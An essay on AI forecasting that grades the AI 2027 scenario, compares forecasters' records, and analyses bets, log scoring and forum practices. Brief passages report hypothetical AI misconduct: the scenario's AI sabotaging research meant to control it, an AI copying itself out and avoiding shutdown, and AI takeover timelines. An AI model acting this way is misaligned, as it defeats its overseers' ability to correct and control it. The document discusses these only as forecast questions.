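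Actual progress may have caught up with the forecast less than the rise from 65% to 70–90% suggests, because the AI Futures Project changed which predictions it counted. It dropped the computing predictions for late 2025 and the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included a bad miss on SWE-bench. It also left out a prediction about a Chinese company's computing power for lack of data. The project disclosed all of this, and there are good reasons to stop grading expired predictions, but the changes mean the two grades aren't directly comparable.

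The August review listed some clear failures. The Chinese government had not merged its AI companies into a national project, which happens in the scenario in mid-2026. Leading American companies had not reached the scenario's level of security. The biggest numerical error was on public concern, because the survey the authors had chosen showed no progress. They wondered whether they had picked the wrong measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. That may well be true, but a forecaster can say it after any miss, and they were right to count this one as an error.

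The big change came on 10 November 2026, in response to METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. A company with one would do better using only AI researchers than only the best human ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

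The 1.7 is ahead of schedule even though the scenario has a speed-up of 1.9 by the end of 2026. The 1.9 applies only to improving algorithms, which *AI 2027* estimated to be about half of AI progress, so it would speed up progress as a whole by only about 1.45 times (1 + half of 0.9). But METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up as low as 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that increase, its contribution would be 1.24, which is behind the scenario. The verdict on *AI 2027* could therefore change again if METR improves its measurement, even if nothing happens in the world.

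The title of the November update says the intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 "After All", which is a little generous to the original forecast. In early 2026 Kokotajlo gave AGI only about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. If it arrives by then, he should get credit for giving 20% when many people gave much less, but not as much as someone who had been confident of 2027 all along.

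In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) collected reactions to METR's report. Paul Christiano thought AI might be able to take over within six to twelve months. Many others remained sceptical.

### Crying wolf

In January 2026, several newspapers reported that an AI expert had pushed back his forecast of when AI might destroy humanity. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Inc., a business magazine, wrote that an expert had predicted that AI "Would End Humanity in 2027" and was now changing his timeline. In AI 2027, the scenario behind these stories, AI wipes people out in 2030, not 2027, and only in one of the two endings.

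The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the other mistakes. The newspapers compared the old most likely year with a new estimate based on medians, which would have appeared to show a delay even if nobody had changed their mind. They also attributed some of Lifland's results, which used more cautious assumptions, to Kokotajlo because the project's website displayed them by default. The website identified the results as Lifland's, but the project switched the default to Kokotajlo's.

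The newspapers were right that Kokotajlo had moved his date. His median for AGI went from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years. Measuring from the year in the title of AI 2027 makes the delay look like three and a half years. A writer who had said only that superintelligence might come soon would have had no date to move, and so would have avoided the headlines. This fits the hypothesis, which predicts that people are punished for being precise.

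The more serious worry is that false alarms will make people ignore later warnings. How much a miss should count against a forecaster depends on the probability they gave. Suppose a sceptic gives a 5% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually everything by the end of 2027. If that doesn't happen, the sceptic will have given the actual outcome only 1.2 times the probability that a 20% forecast like Kokotajlo's did (0.95 divided by 0.80). But a reader who took the title to mean 90% will think the ratio is 9.5 (0.95 divided by 0.10). Most of the damage to Kokotajlo's reputation would then come from that misreading.

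He and his colleagues bear some responsibility for that, since they chose the title. A warning of a 20% danger should be a false alarm four times in five, and it can still be worth giving. The stakes have been higher since November. If the most confident author gives 65%, a miss would favour the same sceptic by 2.7 to one (0.95 divided by 0.35), and the authors would deserve to lose some credibility.

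So far, the punishment seems mild. Kokotajlo gave his Senate testimony eight months after the headlines. Lifland says most of the attention was positive, including from people who thought the scenario was wrong but worth reading. He was more disappointed that so few people wrote good alternative scenarios. The forecasters also got their model corrected, took bets with two critics, and left a record detailed enough for an outsider to track 53 predictions. In the earlier model of credit, precise work was the better choice if a failed claim kept more than an eighth of the credit of a successful one, and their failed claims have probably kept more than that.

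However, we know about these authors because their forecast became famous. Someone whose dated forecast failed without attracting attention may have lost more, but wouldn't appear in a study of well-known cases.

### How other forecasters did

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared dated AI forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that most had underestimated it. Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting world events, were among those who underestimated it most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Leaders of AI companies expected it slightly too soon. When they said something would happen in six months, it tended to take six to 18. Todd ranked *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts.

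| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054 | September 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| Todd, August 2025 | AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September |
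| *AI 2027* | The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Todd included his own failures. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem like those in the first row by the end of 2027. For two of his five formal forecasts, the outcome fell outside his range because he had expected too little. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the end of 2026 may turn out too high. He thinks he went wrong by assuming that the faster progress since 2024 might slow to its old rate. He could not have found that mistake if he had written only that "AI will keep improving."

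These errors are not fully independent, because a forecaster who misjudges how fast AI is improving overall can miss questions about mathematics, programming and revenue for that one reason. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

Forecasts for 2025 in a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, erred in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the results. Participants expected AI to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and it scored 81%. But they expected only about half of the revenue that the leading AI companies actually earned.

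Forecasters who predict AI progress too late seem to attract less ridicule than those who predict it too early. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would make dramatic progress in mathematics, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right within about a year. The newspapers that announced a delayed apocalypse could name a person and a year, whereas the researchers whose mathematics forecast was off by 28 years had answered a survey anonymously. Forecasters who want to avoid embarrassment might therefore do better to predict slow progress, or to answer anonymous surveys, than to be vague.

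People can also profit from publishing a dated forecast. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 was plausible, and then founded an investment fund with the same name.

### Capability is easier to score than alignment

Almost everything in these comparisons is about what AI can do or how much money it makes. The February grading of *AI 2027* did cover some statements about alignment, such as that companies write documents describing how their models should behave and can't be sure the training has worked. The AI Futures Project noted that this was already true when it published the scenario, and called it an easy prediction. An optimist who expected the same technical progress but a good outcome would have scored the same 65%.

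Lifland and his co-authors were much less sure about the frightening part of their scenario. Lifland told AXRP that they had given perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals their misaligned AI develops. He put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everybody at under 50%, and said many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario.

According to the story, people inside the company should start seeing strong evidence of misalignment in 2027, when the AI appears to sabotage research meant to keep it under control. Researchers at a real AI company could look for such sabotage and report how often they find it. In the story, the public finds out only because an employee leaks a memo to The New York Times.

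## Turning a disagreement into a bet or a checkable question

A forecaster can publish a date alone, as Kokotajlo did in 2021. A bet needs an opponent, who has good reason to hunt for loopholes in the wording before agreeing to it. Trying to agree on a bet is therefore a good way for two people who argue about AI to find out whether they expect different things at all. The full procedure has six steps:

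1. Find a crux, a question whose answer would change the mind of at least one side.
2. Choose a public measure that neither side controls.
3. Write the resolution criteria, and argue about edge cases while nobody knows whom they will favour.
4. Get a probability from each side.
5. Set the stakes, in money or in points.
6. Write down how each side would change its views after a yes and after a no.

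Hardly any bet about AI has gone through all six.

### Keeping score in bits

People who don't want to bet money can use the log score. A forecaster's score on a question is the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. Someone who was certain and right scores 0, someone who gave 50% scores −1, and someone who gave 25% scores −2. The difference between two forecasters' scores is the credit that one gains over the other, in bits:

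bits = log₂(A's probability of what happened ÷ B's probability of what happened)

This is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio from Bayes' theorem. Using the logarithm lets people add the results from separate questions. One bit means A gave the outcome twice the probability B did, and ten bits means about a thousand times.

Exaggerating lowers a forecaster's expected score under this rule. If a forecaster believes that an event has a 16% chance and says so, their expected score is −0.63. If they say 50% to sound bold, they will score −1 whether or not the event happens.

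### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano were arguing about how suddenly AI would become powerful. They each gave a probability that an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a very hard contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky said at least 16%. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) published the terms and offered Yudkowsky a last chance to name a higher figure. He then treated Yudkowsky's forecast as 16%.

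| | Yudkowsky's score | Christiano's score | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wins gold | log₂ 0.16 = −2.64 | log₂ 0.08 = −3.64 | 1 bit to Yudkowsky |
| No AI wins gold | log₂ 0.84 = −0.25 | log₂ 0.92 = −0.12 | 0.13 bits to Christiano |

Yudkowsky and Christiano staked only credit, but they could have bet money at any odds between their two probabilities. At odds implying a 12% chance, Yudkowsky would have put up $12 against Christiano's $88, and each would have expected to make $4 on average.

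Both men thought gold unlikely, so Christiano would probably gain only a tiny amount. If his 8% was right, he could expect to earn about 0.04 bits, and would need 25 such bets to earn one bit. He wrote that a bigger portfolio of bets would have been better.

Christiano also carried out the sixth step, which most people skip. He said that if an AI won gold, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. A silver or bronze would change nothing. At first he added that if an AI won gold, people who had trusted the two men equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much. A reader objected that neither man had put much work into the question, and suggested a factor of 1.05. Christiano largely agreed. The formula gives one bit, or a factor of two, but that result holds only if the forecasts came from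 the two men's theories rather than a few hours of guessing.

The bet's resolution criteria grew longer as the date approached. On Manifold's play-money market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano explained that the AI had to finish each day's problems in 4.5 hours and would get no partial credit. Its makers could not adjust it after seeing the problems, or enter a hundred systems and report the best. But he and Yudkowsky had never agreed on the deadline. Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI built before the July 2025 contest. Christiano said he would probably have given 10% for Yudkowsky's looser version. Manifold traders argued over whether a new model could win the bet by solving the 2024 exam, until Christiano said he would judge only by the 2025 contest.

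In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that a language model had solved five of the six problems. Both scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. IMO officials graded Google's answers, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's. The market resolved to yes, so Yudkowsky earned his bit. According to a comment under the original post, Christiano confirmed the result. Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have commented on it publicly.

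Christiano was surer of another forecast. He gave only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of these contests. He counted problem 6 as the hardest unless it was geometry, or unless it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things). In those cases he counted problem 3. In 2025, problem 6 was combinatorics, and neither model solved it. In 2024, a Google system had solved problem 6, but that problem was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so problem 3 counted as the hardest, and the system failed it. Yudkowsky never gave a probability for the hardest problem, so Christiano got no bits for being right. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) called the outcome of the bet "not super clear cut" for this reason.

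Luck also affected the outcome. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) used an American team coach's difficulty ratings, which put the five solved problems at 25 or less and the sixth at 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had so few hard problems. AI systems could already solve problems as difficult as those five, so the main advance was in reliability. Epoch had published what it thought different results would mean before the contest, in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025), which makes its conclusion more credible. Christiano had pointed out in 2022 that an AI with four chances needed only one easy exam.

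The medal also doesn't clearly support either man's theory. Christiano had thought that if he lost, it would probably be because a traditional theorem-proving program won gold in an easy year. The year was easy, but the winners were general-purpose language models. Yudkowsky had said in 2021 that he didn't expect AGI to come from "Stack More Layers", meaning larger versions of the same kind of network. A language model winning gold is hardly evidence for that view, although OpenAI credited new training techniques as well as size. So Yudkowsky gave a better probability than Christiano, but that doesn't show that he had a better theory of AI.

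### Two theories that fit the same present

In a transcript of conversations from September 2021, Christiano, Yudkowsky and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra spend hours looking for a bet. Cotra suggests taking a set of performance measures and betting on how many will rise above their trends. Yudkowsky doubts this would work, because he and Christiano each think their own theory describes the present world well. Each would look up the trend, predict that it would continue, and claim the prediction for his own theory.

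Yudkowsky named events that would make him think Christiano was right, such as a company spending $10 trillion to train one model, or fairly good programmers earning $20 million a year. But Christiano hadn't said that these would happen soon, so he wouldn't be proven wrong if they didn't. Yudkowsky asked him to name similar events that would make him think Yudkowsky was right.

Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to a bet over the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, but they never agreed on terms. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that a machine would prove it before world economic growth reached a sustained 7% a year. Yudkowsky put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at 40% if the end was about five years away, and 65% if it was further off.

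The proof arrived five years later, when world growth was still far below 7%. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the hypothesis, in 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. With a probability of 65% against Christiano's 33%, Yudkowsky would have gained almost one bit, and with 40% he would have gained about a quarter of a bit. But the two men had given probabilities for different events, and nobody had decided whether a proof by a mathematician working with an AI would count as automated. Christiano had also said the next day that such a proof wouldn't surprise him much, so it probably wouldn't have changed his view of takeoff.

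By 2022 Christiano and Yudkowsky had given up looking for something that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely. Christiano wrote that they could not find "any clean disagreements that would resolve before the end of days".

### Fifteen per cent growth in a year

Disagreements about economics are easier to turn into bets because governments already publish the measurements. In August 2026, five people agreed over two days on the terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. The economist Benjamin Moll staked $40,000 against it, and Andrew Ho staked $200,000. The fast-growth side wins $240,000 if inflation-adjusted American output per person grows by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. Otherwise it loses $60,000.

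If p is the probability of such growth, the bet breaks even when:

p × $240,000 = (1 − p) × $60,000

That gives p = 60 ÷ 300, or 20%. Someone who thinks the chance is 30% should expect the fast-growth side to gain $30,000 on average, while someone who thinks it is 5% should expect the other side to gain $45,000. But taking a side shows only whether a person's estimate is above or below 20%. The terms don't include either side's estimate, so nobody can use them to score the result in bits.

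Moll raised the problem of recessions. Suppose output per person falls from 100 to 85 in a slump and recovers to 98 a year later. That is 15.3% growth, but the country is still poorer than before the slump. The bettors agreed to compare each quarter's output per person with the highest level reached at least a year earlier. In this example, 98 is below the old peak of 100, so the fast-growth side gets nothing.

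MacAskill also spotted a loophole that might have cost him money. If AI systems become so important that government statisticians count them as part of the population, output per person could fall during an enormous boom. Counting as many AIs as people would halve the figure. The agreed terms count only humans.

The bettors also needed a rule for revisions, because statisticians correct growth figures for years. The bet settles as soon as an official release shows a qualifying quarter, and later revisions don't reopen it. But if the first figure falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors wait for the government's third estimate. If the agency stops publishing the series, a neutral arbiter decides.

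This makes it a good bet about growth, but it doesn't test whether AI is dangerous. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he doubted rapid growth would come before the end of the world. Someone who agrees with him and expects a superintelligence to kill everyone before it does much for the economy should predict the same growth figures as Moll.

### Milestones that were too easy

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, had put their own scepticism to the test three years earlier. A LessWrong post had given a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. In April 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet up to $1,000 against this. They listed seven milestones:

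- over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many fields
- over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems
- over 80% on a set of competition-level programming problems
- a gold medal at the IMO
- a training run costing about $1 billion
- a robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away
- a self-driving Tesla that makes less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

They offered to bet at even odds that no more than one of these would happen before 2026, and two people accepted. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December 2023, both at least two years before the deadline.

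Barnett decided afterwards that it had been a bad bet even for someone who expected slow progress. Random guessing gets 25% on MMLU, so he didn't think 80% showed much competence. He had also relied on other people's descriptions of MATH, and found the problems fairly easy when he read them. Christiano similarly thought at first that IMO gold by 2025 was out of reach, but became less sure after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. Anyone about to bet on a test should probably try some of the questions first.

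Some readers complained that the bet didn't contradict the post, since a person who gives something a 30% chance has no reason to bet on it at even odds. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so the post's author should think them much more likely than 30%. That is reasonable, but easier milestones reveal less about danger. One reader argued that an AI could be brilliant at software and take over while robots still couldn't wash dishes. Barnett saw a huge gap between AI doing well on a few tests and AI reshaping the economy, so he could have lost the bet and kept his old opinion. To his credit, he moved his forecast for advanced AI earlier.

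A proxy can also give somebody a win for the wrong reason. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus measured a crash by the revenue of three leading companies. One threshold was a quarter in which the chipmaker Nvidia earned less than $8.5 billion from data centres. Remmelt gave himself about a 25% chance of winning, and Marcus gave him about 4%. Most of Marcus's 4% came from events such as one of the companies collapsing because of fraud. In that case, Remmelt would gain 2.6 bits for predicting a crash even if the market hadn't crashed.

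### Making somebody else's forecast checkable

In March 2025, Anthropic told the American government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. By this it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The forecast has a date, but no threshold that an outsider could easily apply. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* supplies one. Redwood, an AI safety research group, wrote it in late 2025 and inferred from Anthropic's statements that powerful AI should be able to do three things with almost no human help:

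- carry out AI research and development
- do the remote part of scientific research at a typical company or laboratory
- do the great majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, Redwood will consider the forecast wrong. It gave the forecast a 6% chance of coming true.

Anthropic had not given a probability. Some of its statements suggested more than 50% and others perhaps 25%, which makes a big difference to the score:

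| If Anthropic meant | Powerful AI arrives in time | It doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1 bits to Anthropic | 0.9 bits to Redwood |
| 25% | 2.1 bits to Anthropic | 0.3 bits to Redwood |

Redwood didn't want to wait until July 2027, so it worked backwards to what people should see in 2026 if Anthropic was right. It took the schedule from *AI 2027* and squeezed it into about 60% of the time:

| Month | How much faster AI makes research engineers | What AI can usually do alone |
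|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | A task that takes an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | A task that takes two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | A task that takes many months |
| December 2026 | Far more | Practically all research engineering |

Redwood expected December 2026 to look like the March row. It said it would raise its 6% estimate to about 15% if AI was on this schedule in June. It also said that if 2026 went as it expected, Anthropic should admit its mistake and publish a new forecast.

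These milestones are precise, but outsiders can't easily check them. Lifland and his colleagues estimated in November that AI alone had made Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Redwood had estimated that a gain that large would require engineers to work ten times as fast. If both figures are right and all the gain came from engineering, Anthropic is roughly on the schedule that Redwood thought so unlikely. But AI may be helping with other parts of the research, and the 1.7 may be too high. Only people inside Anthropic can measure how much faster its engineers work, and even they would find it difficult.

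Redwood's criteria are also its own interpretation of what Anthropic said. Redwood invited corrections, but Anthropic has never agreed to the test and could still say that it meant something less ambitious, which Moll and MacAskill can't do.

An easier measure might not have been better. In early 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood thought this hadn't come true, but also thought the share of code written by AI was a poor measure. By late 2025, AI was probably writing most of the code at Anthropic, but employees there said it made them only 20% to 40% faster.

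### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a more systematic search for cruxes, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran for the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2023. They brought together 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and the concerned group consisted of specialists in the field. For eight weeks, both groups read, argued online and on video calls, and proposed questions that would resolve by 2030.

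| Median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| At the end | 0.12% | 20% |

Many participants said their changes were not due to the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's case well. The groups put in unequal effort, though, with a median of 80 hours for sceptics and 31 for concerned participants.

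One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Sceptics had little patience for long theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would shift their views. The concerned group would worry less if no evaluator found such abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer to one of the top questions would close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

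As Kokotajlo pointed out, near-term events can't separate two groups that both expect them, so a good crux is an event to which the two sides give different probabilities. Suppose the concerned group puts the disputed outcome at 20% and gives some earlier event a 50% chance. It would raise its 20% to 30% if the event happened and lower it to 10% if it didn't. If the sceptics give the event a 10% chance, and that figure is right, the concerned group's estimate will end up at 12% on average (0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 10%).

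The two groups also wanted different evidence. Questions about alignment research mattered most to the concerned participants, while sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and AI seeking power. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress were weak cruxes for both groups. This is discouraging because people mostly bet on economic growth, test scores and revenue, which are easy to measure.

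Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Such outcomes included extinction, a major fall in population and widespread misery. But the median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. Questions that resolve by 2030 are unlikely to settle this difference in timing.

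### When nobody can collect

Suppose the two groups had agreed to score their final forecasts against each other. If 2100 arrives without a catastrophe, the sceptics gain 0.32 bits, which is log₂(0.9988 ÷ 0.80). If AI kills everyone, the concerned group would be due 7.4 bits, but no one would be alive to score the forecasts.

Bets for money have the same problem, but paying the pessimist first partly solves it. The economist Bryan Caplan has already paid Yudkowsky for their bet about the end of the world, and Yudkowsky owes him the winnings if people are still here on 1 January 2030. Another sceptic made a similar bet, described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*. Colbourn gets the money now and has to return about twice as much if the world survives.

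A bet like this is in effect a loan. Doubling the money over four years, for example, means paying interest of 19% a year. A pessimist who can borrow from a bank at 10% would get a better deal there, however sure they are that the world will end. The sceptic also has to trust the pessimist to repay a debt that the pessimist never expected to fall due, and may ask for collateral. One commenter told Colbourn that he would do better to give his money directly to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, than to tie up much more of it in a bet.

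Long bets tie up money even when nobody expects to die. Barnett and Besiroglu also offered a version of their bet that ran until 2030, in which an opponent risked $3,000 to win $1,000. The opponent would have to be more than 75% sure of winning to expect a profit. Even an opponent certain of winning would earn only 33% in almost eight years, or under 4% a year, and could reasonably expect more from the stock market. Barnett and Besiroglu suggested a series of two-year contracts instead. The growth bettors avoided the problem by putting no money aside. They adjust the stakes for inflation and rely on one another's reputations, which is easier for well-known people than for strangers on a forum.

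## Choosing forum rules and keeping public scores

A bet binds only the people who make it, but the people who run a forum can influence thousands of writers at once by changing what authors fill in and what readers can reward. LessWrong and the EA Forum have tried several such changes. Nobody seems to have measured whether any of them made claims more testable, so most of the evidence is about how people use them.

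### Offering to bet

On both forums, readers who doubt a forecast sometimes offer to bet against it. This norm arose informally and needs no software. For example, the EA Forum reposted a piece about AI forecasts from Ajeya Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence, and a commenter offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines.

Offering a bet pushes people to claim only what they would risk money on, and it can expose loose wording. In *2025 Prediction Thread*, habryka (2024), the head of LessWrong, asked users how likely it was that the best AI would score 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. A user called gw said 5%, and offered to stake two dollars against one that it wouldn't happen. Anyone who believed the chance was 60% should have accepted, because they would gain 80 cents on average (0.6 × $2 − 0.4 × $1). Making the offer led gw to notice that the question might include systems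 built specially for mathematics, and to offer only even odds in that case. It also led another reader to ask whether OpenAI's scores should count, since the company had seen many of the answers.

The betting norm's weakness is that it mostly affects people who already name dates, because nobody can bet on an undated warning.

### The "epistemic status" line

Many posts open with a line such as "Epistemic status: fairly confident, but I only spent two hours on this." *Epistemic status*, an explainer on the EA Forum, quotes a definition that covers the author's confidence, how much reputation they would stake on the idea, and what tests it has passed. The blogger muflax used an early version, with tags such as "strongly believed". Gwern copied it, and Scott Alexander copied Gwern. Raemon (2018), in *[Feature Idea] Epistemic Status*, suggested building an epistemic status line into LessWrong,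 where Raemon works. One reader supported the idea only if authors had to choose from a fixed list.

An epistemic status line rewards people for admitting doubt, but it doesn't make their claims testable. "Epistemic status: speculative" hedges a confident claim but names no observation or date. In *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing*, Zuegel admits to first using these lines as a hack for publishing half-baked ideas. Readers responded with praise. Zuegel still thinks the practice is honest and useful, and a forum does need rough ideas. But if the line makes vague work easier to publish, it makes vagueness more attractive. In the earlier model, halving the effort of vague work from 0.10 to 0.05 would double its advantage over precise work.

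A forum could fix this by changing the prompt to "What would change my mind, and by when?" Authors would need a few minutes to answer, and some would have to admit that they couldn't.

### Separate votes for quality and agreement

With only one kind of vote, readers can't show that they disagree with a comment but think it is well argued. LessWrong tested alternatives in early 2022, including in *Open Thread—Jan 2022 [Vote Experiment!]* (2022), and in June it added a separate agreement vote to all new comment threads. The EA Forum followed about two months later. Only the vote on quality changes the author's karma. One user insisted that the site should never add up a person's agreement votes, because that would reward uncontroversial comments.

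This lets an unpopular view earn credit. How often it does is unclear, and users have said that the two scores still tend to rise and fall together. A researcher could compare the karma of dissenting comments from before and after June 2022, though the readership changed over the same period.

Agreement votes do little to encourage testable claims, because people can agree with an untestable claim as easily as with a testable one. When a comment makes several claims, the votes also don't show which ones readers agree with. One proposal would let authors name the claim that readers vote on. A critic replied that if Yudkowsky had chosen "at least a 50% chance of extinction" for "AGI Ruin", agreement with that sentence would have looked like agreement with the whole post. That risk is real, but authors would at least have to say which claim mattered most, and anyone coding the post for testability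 would no longer have to guess which one it was.

### Predictions inside posts

In late 2020, LessWrong began letting users embed forecasting questions made with a tool called Elicit. The EA Forum added the same feature that December, according to its *Forum update* (2020). LessWrong launched its own version four years later. An author highlights a sentence in a comment and clicks on a crystal ball, and any logged-in reader can then assign a probability to that sentence.

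This is so easy partly because nobody has to write resolution criteria. habryka didn't want site-wide scoring because he didn't want people to worry too much about exact wording. Without exact wording, though, readers may be forecasting different things. When he asked whether we would observe a leading AI system copy itself out and run the copy in 2025, answers ranged from 1% to 80%. Some of that range is real disagreement, but the question also didn't say whether a staged test would count. habryka said he would settle such matters by his own best judgement.

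Scoring the answers takes care even when the outcome is clear. One user gave a 95% chance that OpenAI's valuation would pass $300 billion in 2025, and another gave 35%. The valuation reached $500 billion in October, which would favour the first user by 1.4 bits if both had answered on the same day. But the display shows names and percentages without dates, and someone who answered in the summer had a much easier task. The site stores the time of each answer, so a scorer could adjust for this. The older Elicit tool had a worse problem, because it stopped displaying forecasts that users had withdrawn.

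A LessWrong developer said the team might or might not build a leaderboard after a year. If no one goes back to resolve the questions, embedded predictions get people to commit themselves but don't reward them for being right.

### LessWrong's annual review

LessWrong's most ambitious device sends readers back to old posts. The first annual review began in November 2019 and covered posts from 2018. Raemon set out the current procedure in *The 2023 LessWrong Review*:

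1. For two weeks, users nominate posts by voting for them. A post needs two positive votes to continue.
2. For four weeks, users write reviews. A post needs at least one.
3. For two weeks, users cast final votes, and about 50 posts win a permanent place on a "Best of LessWrong" page.

A vote of strength n takes n × (n + 1) ÷ 2 points, so a 1 takes one point, a 4 takes 10 and a 9 takes 45. A voter with 500 points can cast 50 fours but only 11 nines. Unlike ordinary karma, this makes people ration their highest praise.

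But they are rating importance, on a scale from 1 for a post that "was good" to 9 for one that was "a crucial piece of intellectual progress". Accuracy comes up only in optional questions suggested to reviewers, which include whether the post makes accurate claims and whether it has "a subclaim" they can test.

*Voting Results for the 2024 Review* reports that users wrote 4,826 posts in 2024. Voters nominated 671 of these, 196 got a review and a positive score, and 50 won. The results don't measure whether anything in the posts came true, and nobody seems to have checked whether the review favours posts whose predictions held up.

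Predictions don't seem to have much effect on which posts do well in LessWrong's annual reviews. *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (RobertM, 2023) lists the leading nominees, including "AGI Ruin", "Simulators" and "Reward is not the optimization target". All three are mainly arguments about how to think about AI. The winners in *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* include "We don't trade with ants" and a guide to reaching a state of mind in which new ideas arise. Posts like these can deserve to win, but we learn little about forecasting from votes for them.

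The review's organisers do want it to catch mistakes. In their December 2025 announcement, *Are we full of bullshit?*, they argued that LessWrong needs a way to check whether ideas still make sense once the excitement has worn off. A commenter replied that the review will probably fail at this because nobody in it is trying to falsify anything, and proposed an "anti-review" to find posts that were popular but wrong. Someone else answered that people could just look for high-karma posts that did badly in the review.

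That shortcut would mostly find posts that were never meant to last. *The LessWrong Team Was Selling Dollars For 86 Cents* reports that popular fundraising appeals, April Fools' jokes, project announcements and obituaries tend to lose in the review. The post is about automatic prediction markets, which LessWrong announced in February 2024 in kave's *Announcing 'The LeastWrong' and review winner post pages*. Whenever a post reaches 100 karma, a bot opens a market on whether it will win in the review. About 50 of the 364 such posts from 2024 could win, so each market starts at 14%. Betting against a post then costs 86 units of play money and pays 100 if the post loses. Many of the markets had no traders, and betting against an obituary at 14% was an easy profit. Even with perfect prices, these markets would predict what voters will like, which may have little to do with what is true.

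The rules also discourage criticism. A post needs a review to reach the final vote, so a critic who writes the first one helps the post qualify. A user suggested that critical reviews shouldn't count towards this requirement. The organisers' remedy is to display any review with at least 10 karma beside the winning post. They were still short of critics in January 2026, when *Deeper Reviews for the top 15 of the 2024 Review* extended the discussion period and appealed for more.

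LessWrong's history of the review lists a set of polls from January 2021 in which readers could give probabilities for 26 claims from the posts under review. These polls were the closest thing to a test of accuracy, and they were probably a one-off. Someone could now check how many of the claims have turned out true.

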